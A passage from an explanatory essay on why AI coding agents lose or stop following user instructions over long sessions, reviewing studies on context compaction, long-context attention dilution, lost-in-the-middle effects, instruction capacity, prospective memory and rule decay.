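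| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

The models all had the same summarisation prompt, with an instruction to include constraints that should persist, so the differences come from the models themselves. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries. The two GPT models fit this pattern, but Claude Opus 4.6 came out a month before GPT-5.4 and kept far more, so age can't be the whole explanation. The figures may understate the losses. When one of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand, most disagreements were over rules that the judging model had marked as kept but the researcher considered missing.

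Salle and colleagues also looked at SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 44 sessions that included a compaction, they found 269 constraints that users had stated beforehand. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a stricter second judge. Only 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify what to build, were lost, but so were 35.9% of process instructions, which concern how the agent should work, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which put something off limits. The last two percentages are based on small groups, with only 39 process instructions.

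The developer's rule about the test suite is a process instruction, and the rule about the billing folder is a scope exclusion. Based on these figures, each would have had roughly a one in three chance of being lost at the first compaction.

The overall loss of 19% in real sessions is far below CONPACT's 83%, but the two studies used different models and counted different things. Over a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which the agent works on directly and so has reason to mention again. CONPACT places a constraint in the first message of a largely unrelated history, and nobody mentions it again.

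### Why the goal outlasts the rules

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to carry on. To continue a repair, an agent must know which bug it is fixing and what it has tried. Constraints, such as an instruction to stay out of the billing folder, are needed "only to continue correctly", as they put it, so the agent can carry on without them.

Almost everything about the goal leaves some mark in the project's files, which the agent can check after a summary. If the summary leaves out half the details of a repair, the agent can open the code to see what it has changed, and the failing test will still fail. The files show no sign of the rule about the billing folder, because obeying it means leaving the folder as it was. Unless someone has written the rule into a file that the agent reads again, such as CLAUDE.md, the only copy is in the context.

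Keeping a complete copy of the history doesn't necessarily solve this. Salle and colleagues saved the entire context to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Task scores were no better than with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers did not report whether the file helped agents keep to the rules. It could help only if the agent opened it, and an agent that has lost a rule may see no reason to do so.

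The hypothesis fits the pattern in the real sessions, where specifications of the product survived and instructions about the work often didn't. But nobody has tested it by varying only how useful an instruction is for continuing the work. Repetition could produce a similar pattern, because agents repeatedly mention features as they build them, and Wang and colleagues found that repeated constraints survive more often. Both explanations could be true, since an agent will keep mentioning an instruction that it needs for its work.

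Losing a rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it, and the evidence for that is weaker. In the program-rebuilding tasks, Salle and colleagues excluded runs in which the agent had broken a rule before the first compaction. In the remaining runs, agents broke a missing rule on 23 of 3,940 opportunities (0.6%) and a rule still in the summary on 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%). Agents broke missing rules more often in both settings, but either difference could be due to chance.

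Compaction also can't explain a violation that came before it. In ten of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before its first compaction. The violation could even lead to the omission, since a model that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it in the summary.

The inbox experiment produced a much larger effect, probably because the missing instruction concerned what the agent was likely to do next. An agent sorting email for deletion already has the delete tool and a list of candidates, while an agent rebuilding a file manager from its documentation can work for hours without needing the internet. If this explanation is right, the lost instructions to worry about are those that hold the agent back from something it would otherwise be likely to do during the task, such as committing a repair that appears to be finished.

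### Storing constraints separately

Wang and colleagues tried asking more firmly for the constraints by adding a sentence that told the model to preserve every requirement meant to govern future responses when summarising the chat histories. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, another open-weight model, but both models still left out most of the constraints.

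Their other solution stores lasting constraints in a list outside the conversation. A small language model with nine billion weights reads each message from the user as it arrives. If it finds a lasting constraint, it adds a one-sentence version to the list, which the harness appends to the summary after each compaction. The summariser never rewrites the list, so it can't drop anything from it. With this extractor, retention was 90.3% in chats, 93.7% with tool-using agents and 95.1% in research tasks. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Extraction took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

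The extractor works well partly because the test constraints open with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognise. Its instructions limit it to recording what would clearly still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. It discards doubtful cases and anything that concerns only the current task. Yue's instruction might not qualify, since "don't action until I tell you to" could easily refer to that one inbox. A looser standard would catch more instructions of this kind, but it would also fill the list with requests that the agent has already dealt with.

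The extractor also reads only the user's messages and, for reference, the agent's previous reply, so the list would omit a testing rule that a coding agent found in a contributor guide.

### Losing the reasons and keeping the instructions

In spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code deleted the agent's reasoning but left users' instructions in place. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, the reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that Claude can see on later turns why it made its earlier edits and tool calls.

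On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to save money when users returned to sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software deleted even the reasoning from the work under way. Claude kept going, but "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen" its course. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

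An agent in this state would still have the developer's rule about the test suite, but it might not know that it had already ruled out the date-checking function as the source of the bug, so it could investigate that function again. It could also skip steps. Suppose the agent had switched off a check to isolate the error and had noted only in its reasoning that it must switch the check back on before committing. Once that reasoning was gone, the agent could commit with the check still off. This would be a lapse even though all the developer's instructions were still in the context.

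An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning is easier to notice than one that has lost an instruction, because it repeats itself and looks faulty. Anthropic still had trouble at first telling complaints about the bug apart from normal variation in user feedback. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and for most of that time an earlier change, which made the model reason less by default, was also lowering quality. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Yue's agent, by contrast, worked through the inbox quickly and in a sensible order, so only someone who remembered the original instruction could have known that it should have been waiting.

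Benchmark scores show a similar difference, at least for one model. When Salle and colleagues removed older reasoning from the context before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the other two models' scores held steady. In the program-rebuilding tasks, GPT-5.4's summaries omitted more than half of the rules on average, but its scores stayed about the same however often the harness compacted the context.

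## Instructions that are still in the context but have no effect

An agent can also skip a step when the instruction to take it is still in the context, word for word. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose system prompt tells it to always run tests after editing code. Late in a long session, the instruction is "still there in the system prompt", but the model no longer follows it. The paper attributes this to the instruction's position at the beginning of the context, far from the recent messages. An instruction can also lose its effect because the context is very long, because other text resembles or contradicts it, or because the agent has too many instructions to follow at once.

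### How a long context dilutes attention

Attention weights come from relevance scores, one for each earlier token, which a function called softmax converts into shares of a fixed total. If there are *m* tokens with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, then:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₘ))

Here exp(*s*) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power *s*. Suppose the rule about the test suite were a single token with a score of 7, and *n* other tokens each had a score of 0. The rule's weight would be e⁷/(e⁷ + *n*), and e⁷ is about 1,097. With 1,000 other tokens, the rule gets about 52% of the weight. With 100,000, it gets about 1%, although its score hasn't changed. To get back to 52%, it would need a score of about 11.6.

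By the same arithmetic, similar text takes more weight away from the rule than unrelated text does. A second token with a score of 7 takes away the same amount as 1,097 ordinary tokens do.

Real models do much better than this example suggests. Each layer has many attention heads, separate copies of the mechanism with their own scores, and training makes some of them good at finding particular information. These heads can score unrelated text so low that thousands of extra tokens hardly matter. Information can also travel in stages. An early layer may copy the gist of a rule into a later token, or the agent may repeat the rule in its reasoning trace, which makes it recent again. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) tested whether a small model with 1.5 billion weights could find one fact among up to 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence. The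 model succeeded at least 96% of the time.

### Lost in the middle

The best-known study of position is *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023). They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points. Models built for long contexts had the same weakness.

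One proposed cause is causal masking, the rule that each token can draw only on tokens before it. The first tokens can therefore influence everything that follows, and this influence accumulates from layer to layer. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives mathematically that influence is U-shaped across the context even in an untrained model. Causal masking strengthens the influence of the start, while residual connections, which carry each token's own information straight from one layer to the next, strengthen that of the last token. The influence of the middle shrinks roughly as 1/(*H* − 1)!, where *H* is the number of layers, so with ten layers the factor is about 1 in 360,000. Chowdhury describes this as a starting point that training may overcome.

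Other explanations concern position encoding, the part of a model that represents the order of tokens. A common type called RoPE tends to reduce the attention scores of distant tokens. This would help explain why models do well with text at the end of the context, but not why they do well with text at the beginning.

Training data also affects which parts of the context a model favors. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) kept the questions and target answers the same and changed only how the training contexts were arranged. Putting the most misleading documents first taught the model a stronger preference for recent text, and reversing their order shifted the preference the other way. The preference for recent text was strongest when the answer appeared only late in the training contexts. All these causes could operate together, with training strengthening or weakening a bias that comes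 from the architecture.

The effect is now small in the strongest models, at least on the original kind of task. Li and colleagues repeated the design with twenty documents, 500 questions per language and five positions for the right document. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for a small Qwen model. DeepSeek-V4's gap was larger in Arabic, at 6.2 points. Most models' accuracy still followed a faint U-shape across positions, but position had almost no effect on DeepSeek models that reasoned at length before answering. However, twenty documents are far less text than an agent accumulates in three hours. The question at the end of the prompt also identifies what the model has to find, whereas a coding agent about to commit gets no such reminder about the test suite.

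McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested the position of a standing instruction instead. The study varied the project's instruction file across 1,650 Claude Code sessions. In most sessions, the file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the instruction, the agent added this comment to none of 1,669 functions, so its presence shows that the instruction had an effect. McMillan placed the instruction at five points in a 250-line file, from line 2 to the last line, and found no detectable difference. Whether the file had 25 lines or 500 also made no detectable difference. The evidence that file size has no effect is fairly strong. For position, the study only failed to find an effect, and even the last line of such a file comes early in a long session.

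The odds that the agent would add the comment fell by about 5.6% with each additional function, and it typically first omitted the comment at the fourth. The decline was uneven and differed between tasks, and McMillan noticed it only while analysing the data. Half of the sessions lasted 14 turns or fewer, so a full context window probably doesn't explain the decline.

### Length by itself

Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, gave the name "context rot" to the way models become less reliable as their input grows. Its report *Context Rot* (July 2025) tested 18 models on several simple tasks. In one, the model had to find a sentence, the "needle", in a long text. Performance fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the question and the needle were less similar in meaning. Performance didn't differ notably across the 11 needle positions Chroma tried, so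 the lost-in-the-middle effect doesn't explain this decline.

A second experiment used questions about a user's chat history. The models got either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens), and all of them did better with the short version. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the full history didn't include the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. But the full history also contained distracting material, and the model had to find the relevant passages in it, so length wasn't the only difference.

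Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate finding information from using it. They put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the context and the question at the end, with filler in between. When filler brought the context to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the facts and the question exactly for 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy on those 1,000 problems was 24.2% lower than without filler. In an example with 25,000 blank spaces as filler, a model correctly restated that x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, then wrote that it couldn't work out x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

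This could also explain a coding agent that can recite its rule about the test suite and breaks it a minute later.

Du and colleagues also masked the filler, hiding it from the attention mechanism but leaving a gap of the same length in the position numbers. The two open models they tested still lost at least 7.9 points at 30,000 masked tokens, which suggested that length alone harms performance. Liu disputes this. In a retrieval task, masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered the small model's score by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Liu argues that such gaps never occur in training, so masking tests how models handle unfamiliar input.

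Blank spaces may also be an unusual input. On multiple-choice questions, about 4,000 tokens of blank space reduced the small model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text reduced it only to 57.5%. Neutral text seems to do little harm when a model only has to look something up. It is less clear whether it does more harm when the model has to reason, because Liu didn't test neutral text beyond about 4,000 tokens on those questions. The commercial models in Du and colleagues' study mostly lost less than the open ones. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points with blank spaces, and Gemini 2.0 got better at maths.

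Newer models have almost solved the problem of looking up facts in a long context, but they still do badly at some other long-context tasks. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with inputs of about 512,000 tokens. The models scored close to the maximum on recalling facts, but often did no better than simple guessing strategies when they had to track which cup a ball was under after many swaps, or how many coins were in each pile. They had been told not to write code to solve these problems, which an agent might do. *ATLAS* (2026), which covers 26 models and up to a million tokens, found that scores on a broader set of long-context tests fall steadily up to 128,000 tokens, after which the models' scores diverge sharply.

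Following the developer's rule depends partly on tracking whether the full test suite has been run since the last edit, and no single sentence in the context contains that answer. If the agent ran the suite an hour ago and has changed two files since, recalling that the tests passed could lead it to skip the run it now needs.

### Similar and outdated text

Liu's experiments compared contexts of the same length with different contents. The model had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and answer a question about it. When the surrounding text consisted of similar statements, the small model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the river. In shorter contexts, five models answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time when there were no such statements and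 25% to 52% when there was at least one.

However, nothing distinguished the right code from the others, so even a perfect reader would sometimes have had to guess. Wang and Sun (2025) used a fairer test in *Unable to Forget*. They showed models a stream of updates to as many as 46 categories, asked for the latest value of each, and told them it was always the last one listed for that category. The task resembles reading a patient's most recent blood pressure from a chart with several earlier readings.

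Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of earlier values, and in many models it approached zero. The wrong answers were mostly values that had since been replaced. Accuracy fell even when the input length stayed the same. Larger models resisted interference from earlier values better, but models with larger context windows did not. Telling a model to forget the earlier values, or marking them as outdated, barely helped.

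An agent's context often contains outdated material. The developer might say early on, "Just run the date tests for now", and later ask for the full suite again. By the commit, the context might contain fifty commands that each ran six tests and none that ran the full suite. If interference works the same way here, the agent's next test command is likely to resemble the previous fifty.

Instructions may not work the same way, because following one differs from looking up a value. In some of McMillan's sessions, a second file contradicted the instruction about the comment by telling the agent not to put such comments inside functions. Compliance didn't detectably change, and the statistics favoured no effect. One clear contradiction may do less harm than dozens of outdated examples, but McMillan didn't compare the two.

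### Many instructions at once

A model may miss some instructions if there are enough of them, even in a short context. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, July 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark that asks a model to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words, each counted as an instruction. When 500 words were specified, the best of the 20 models tested included about 68% of them.

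Models left some words out and altered others, such as writing "accountable" in place of "accountability". With few instructions, many models made both kinds of error about equally often, but with 500, every model left out at least four words for each one it altered.

| Model | Accuracy, 100 words | Accuracy, 500 words | Omissions per alteration, 100 words | Omissions per alteration, 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
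| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 68.9% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| o3 (high effort) | 98.2% | 62.8% | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.4% | 48.9% | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 15.4% | 4.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27.2% | 6.7% | 24.0 | 34.9 |

A missing word is harder to interpret than an altered one, which suggests that the instruction had some influence on the text. OpenAI's o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens when it had 500 words to include, so roughly every third word would have had to come from the list. Some of its omissions may have resulted from keeping the report short rather than from losing track of the list. Position in the list mattered most at around 150 to 200 instructions, where models failed more often on later ones. With 300 or more, errors were spread more evenly.

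These figures are out of date for the leading models. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test in spring 2026. Its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that some new models included all 500 words, so the company expanded the list to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

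The new models also fail differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway, and its output included an explanation that thousands of exact terms wouldn't fit into a coherent report. The GPT-5.5 failure looks more like a declined step than a neglected instruction, because the output included the requirement and a reason for not meeting it.

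Including a word is an easy instruction because the model has to comply only once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 harder instructions at a time, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, avoiding a certain letter or making each sentence longer than the last. GPT-5.5 was again the best, but when given seven instructions, it followed all of them less than half the time. For 12 of the models, the success rate fell below half with three or fewer. As instructions were added, compliance fell most for those the model had to keep track of throughout the text and hardly at all for simple yes-or-no choices. Asking the model to plan first didn't help.

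Vasileva also found that the failures were nearly independent, so failing at one instruction did little to predict whether the model would fail at another. The model followed each instruction somewhat less reliably as the total grew. There was almost no sign that particular pairs interfered with each other, as they might have if the instructions had been competing for a fixed supply of attention.

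GPT-5.5 can therefore handle thousands of instructions or fewer than seven, depending on what the instructions require. The developer gave the coding agent only two side constraints, but these were added to a system prompt and an instruction file. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a study of instructions from real agent applications, where even the best model followed every instruction less than 30% of the time. The type of instruction may also matter, since *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that prohibitions lost their effect over a conversation while requirements kept theirs.

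### Whether an agent can have a lapse of attention

Saying that an agent "stopped paying attention" to a rule can be partly literal, because attention weights can fall and change what a model does. In Liu's tests, the heads that were best at finding the right statement gave it 51% to 77% of their attention in a short context, but only 17% to 31% when it was among similar statements. That share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in errors, while context length explained only 2% to 8%. The small model kept working after some loss of attention, but failed abruptly once the share dropped below about 35%.

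The correlation doesn't show that the low weight caused the errors, because Liu didn't change the weights. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports an experiment that did. Directing more attention to passages in the middle of the context made Qwen3 models substantially better at finding answers there, enough to invert the U-shaped curve. Directing more attention to all passages at once didn't help and could make the problem slightly worse. Attention therefore affects whether a model uses a passage, and the effect depends on how much attention the passage gets relative to the rest.

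The comparison with human attention is misleading in other ways. A person whose mind wanders while reading can miss a sentence entirely, but a model's calculations cover every token in the context each time it writes a new one. A low weight is a small number in those calculations and isn't evidence about awareness. People also get tired, whereas the coding agent is the same after three hours as it was at the start. Only the text in its context has changed, so a new session with the same rule starts without the accumulated text.

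According to Wang and Sun, outdated information also interferes with human recall, but the decline levels off as more of it accumulates, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling. People can also use an instruction to disregard earlier material. Wang and Sun suggest that people detach old associations before storing new ones, and that language models have no equivalent mechanism. The old value remains in full in a model's context and can compete with the new one every time.

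A low attention weight on a rule doesn't prove that the agent neglected it. The agent may have used the rule earlier to write the plan it is now following, or other tokens may carry the rule's content forward. An agent may also attend closely to a rule that it considers and decides to break, so a high weight doesn't prove that the rule had its intended effect.

The reasoning trace has a similar limitation, because an agent can follow a rule without mentioning it. The agents in McMillan's study, for example, could add a comment to a function without first writing down why. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that guidance from a system prompt twenty turns earlier didn't appear in any of 1,705 blocks of visible reasoning, but that doesn't show that the guidance had no effect.

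Changing the text and observing what the agent does is more informative. Kutomanov describes a study in which models had to follow up to six formatting rules during a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The rules had been in the context all along, and the models were able to follow many of the rules they had been breaking, so the rules must have had too little effect in their original position.

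The opposite change is to delete the rule. If the coding agent skips the full test suite just as often with the rule in its context as without it, the rule has no effect, whatever attention weight it receives. A difference would show that the rule has some effect in general, but the agent could still have neglected it when it made the untested commit. In McMillan's study, the same instruction could work for the first three functions in a session and fail for the fourth.

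## Instructions to act later and instructions not to act

The rule "Run the full test suite before committing" requires no action until the developer's agent finishes the repair. That takes nearly three hours, and then the agent has to act on the rule within a turn or two. Doing so takes prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out a plan without being asked about it. Recall on request is easier because the question is a reminder of the plan. The rule about the billing folder, by contrast, applies throughout, and the agent follows it by leaving the folder alone. Two studies from spring 2026 give conflicting evidence on which kind of instruction fails first.

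Highly trained people also forget to do things they intended to do. The Association for Psychological Science's *When We Forget to Remember* describes a surgical team that completes a difficult operation and closes the incision with a forceps still inside the patient. Presumably everyone on the team knew that the instruments had to come out. The article summarises a review by R. Key Dismukes, a NASA scientist, who also discusses airline disasters in which pilots were interrupted during a preflight task and went on to the next one, unaware that they hadn't finished. The risk increases when one task goes wrong, because people concentrate on the problem and fail to switch back to their other tasks. A coding agent that spends an hour on a stubborn error and then commits without a step it was told to do first looks similar, though the cause may be quite different.

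### Knowing a rule and acting on it

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between recalling something and acting on it. In one scenario, a user mentions early in a conversation that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi. After the conversation has moved on to other things, the user writes "I've arrived", and a good assistant would bring up the cello without being asked. The benchmark has 1,265 tasks of this kind, built from 488 scenarios. For 440 of the scenarios, the researchers also wrote a control that ends the same conversation with a direct question, such as where the cello is. A model that can answer this question but doesn't mention the cello when the user arrives has the information and fails to use it.

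GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered the direct questions correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens, but its rate of unprompted warnings fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest. The newer GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, did much better, giving the warning in 98% of the standard conversations, which average 2,500 tokens, and in 93% of those with 40,000. But it also tended to warn unnecessarily, and when the user had already dealt with the risk, it correctly gave no warning in only 44% of the standard conversations and 40% of the longer ones.

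In most of these scenarios, the user mentions something relevant, such as the cello, but doesn't ask for a reminder, so a model that says nothing may never have represented the step. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4.1 on versions in which the user did ask for one. In scenarios like the one with the cello, this raised its score from 57% to 100% in standard conversations and from 31% to 81% at 40,000 tokens. The request helped less when the user's last message also contained another task, with GPT-4.1 giving the reminder only 41% of the time at 40,000 tokens. This condition is the closest to the developer's session, where the agent has a standing instruction, a long context and other work to do at the critical moment.

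The wording of the cue made a large difference. GPT-4o still succeeded about 90% of the time at 100,000 tokens in scenarios about following a user's stated policy, where the later message tends to repeat words from the policy. In most other scenarios, the later message shared no content words with the earlier instruction. An agent might therefore remember a rule that mentions committing more reliably than "test everything before you finish", though this extrapolates from chats to coding.

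Hard work between the early fact and the later cue also seems to interfere. In another experiment, Qwen3 had to solve a competition maths problem in between. It succeeded at the memory task about 76% of the time when the maths took around 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% when it took 50,000. When the reasoning was of similar length, it did better after solving the problem (47%) than after failing to (38%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that struggling unsuccessfully with a problem leaves the model with less spare capacity. But there were 272 runs in one group and 143 in the other, so the gap could be due to chance.

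*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found a similar gap between knowing explicit rules and following them. Models developed ideas under set constraints and could restate those constraints with 97.3% accuracy at the end of the conversation, yet some of their ideas broke them. Asking the agent to state a rule is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow that rule. If the agent answers correctly a minute before the commit, the developer learns that the rule is still available to it. But the question also puts the rule back among the most recent text, so the agent may then run the tests because someone asked.

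### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a psychological test played like a board game, in which players have to remember errands while going about an imaginary day. The adapted version covers seven days in 80 steps and has 81 scored errands, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening or booking an appointment when a slot opens. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, chooses how to continue an everyday activity such as making breakfast, and may carry out any errands that are due. The menu of possible actions also contains decoys. The clock, the inbox and nine other sources of information stay hidden unless the agent checks them.

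An agent could complete every errand by selecting everything on the menu at every step, so the score has to penalise unnecessary actions as well as missed ones:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of errands done at the right step, FP the number of actions that weren't due, and FN the number of due errands left undone at that step. The best of eight agent setups scored 65.1%. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to a GPT-5.4 agent, but the results tables give it as the average of eight models. GPT-5.4 itself scored 79.1% with the same setup. Each combination of model and setup went through the same week only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

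In the best setup, the agent could switch on a periodic nudge to check the hidden sources. Sending the nudge automatically every 30 minutes was worse overall, with an average score of 57.8%, compared with 60.0% for agents with no help. The agents caught more of the errands that depended on the clock (60%, up from 46% with no nudges), but unnecessary actions across all eight models rose from 199 to 489.

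Errands that depended on a hidden source other than the clock failed most often, succeeding only 10% of the time even in the best setup. In many of these failures, the agent didn't check the source. The developer's agent doesn't have to check anything, because its cue to run the tests is its own next action. Another failure that Liu and Gabriel describe is closer to its case. GPT-5.4 reached a step where two errands were due, one suggested by the scene and one it had taken on earlier to do at that point. It did only the first.

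A separate list of pending intentions helps considerably. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) stored each intention outside the conversation with its trigger, action and status, and used ordinary program code to track which were still open. This raised DeepSeek-Chat's score from 67.7% to 82.9%. Six conventional memory systems, which save notes and retrieve those that seem relevant, all lowered the score instead. A note can be relevant long before it is time to act. In an example from *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two such systems retrieved a plan to phone an insurance desk when something related came up, and proposed making the call too early.

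Bei and colleagues built a similar list and added a separate check, at each step, of whether anything on it was due. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 52% to 76%. When they discarded the pending intentions at every new event, the score fell by only about two points, so most of the improvement must have come from other parts of the system, such as the repeated check. This fits the results from TriggerBench, where models usually had the information but failed to use it in time.

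### Rules that apply at the end of a reply

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) looked for the same kind of failure within a single reply. Each prompt, taken from a standard test of formatting rules, combined a writing task with a rule, such as writing entirely in capital letters. Mittal then added a second task, such as answering a trivia question, solving maths problems or summarising a news story. Without the second task, the three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B) followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. According to the abstract, the second task lowered compliance by 2% to 21%. In the results table, the drops range from 1 point (Llama with a trivia question) to 19.5 points (o4-mini with five maths problems).

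Compliance fell most for requirements that apply at the end of the reply. With one maths problem added, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and by 17 in each of the other two models. Compliance with rules against using commas or particular words hardly fell. Only six prompts tested each type of rule, so the individual figures are rough. Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply "never use a comma" with every word it writes, whereas a closing phrase only comes after hundreds of words about something else.

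A misunderstanding could explain many of these failures equally well. One prompt asks for a rap about Alexander the Great, tells the model to finish the song with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then asks for a summary of a news story. The model o4-mini ended its song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath. The scoring program counted this as a failure because the reply didn't end with "Peace!", but the instruction was about the song. Mittal read 187 failures in which the model got the second task right and sorted them into five groups. Going by the group descriptions, in 169 of these cases the model applied the rule in one part of the reply but not in another. In some of them, the model may have followed the rule as it understood it.

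The same doubt applies to the study's most practical result, which is about reminders. Mittal moved the rule to the top of the prompt under the words "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended the prompt with a sentence telling the model to remember it. Compliance was 90% to 100% in every condition. But the new prompts also left out the original writing task, so the reply no longer had a first part that the rule might seem to apply to. In a separate test with one to five rules at once, Mittal varied only the final reminder, and average compliance was 1.7 to 5.8 points higher with it. Compliance fell in a few combinations, though each of these had only ten prompts.

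Trailing reminders helped much more in the multi-turn study that Kutomanov describes, perhaps because the original rules are further away in a long conversation.

### Prohibitions in a long conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, by Yeran Gamage, reports the opposite pattern. Its main finding is that models increasingly did things they had been told not to do, while they mostly kept doing what they had been told to do. An "omission constraint" in the title is a prohibition, so a model breaks it by doing something, such as writing a bullet point. A "commission constraint" is a requirement, and breaking it is an omission.

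Twelve models each investigated a simulated fault in a web application. On the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules (three requirements and five prohibitions). After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules. In some trials, the context contained about 10,000 extra tokens of tool descriptions. Gamage reports 4,416 trials, apparently excluding another 360 from a control condition run on only two of the models.

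The best-known figures come from the trials without the extra descriptions. Mistral Large 3's compliance fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while it included a required incident number every time. The abstract describes the first of these as "omission compliance", but it is the result for a single rule, the one against bullet points. Rule-by-rule results exist for only four of the twelve models. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, showed no decay, and without the extra descriptions it never broke a rule. The others did as follows:

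| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 → turn 25 | Nemotron 120B, turn 5 → turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 → turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
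| No headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

The rule against bullet points accounts for much of the effect. Mistral also stopped following its rule against code blocks, but the models kept following most of the other prohibitions about as well as the requirements. The bullet-point rule was also partly a requirement, since the policy file told the models to use numbered lists only and never bullet points. Qwen left out the required closing audit tag in more than half of its summaries at every depth, while Nemotron followed all three requirements better late in the conversation than early on. These results vary almost as much within each type of rule as between types, although Gamage concludes that a rule's type determines whether models keep following it.

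### What could explain both results

Qwen missed the audit tag more often than any other requirement. The tag has to come at the very end of the reply, so this result matches Mittal's findings on closing phrases. Here the rule clearly covered the whole reply, so Qwen is less likely to have misunderstood its scope. Timing may therefore be a real weakness, at least in some models, though Mistral almost always included the tag.

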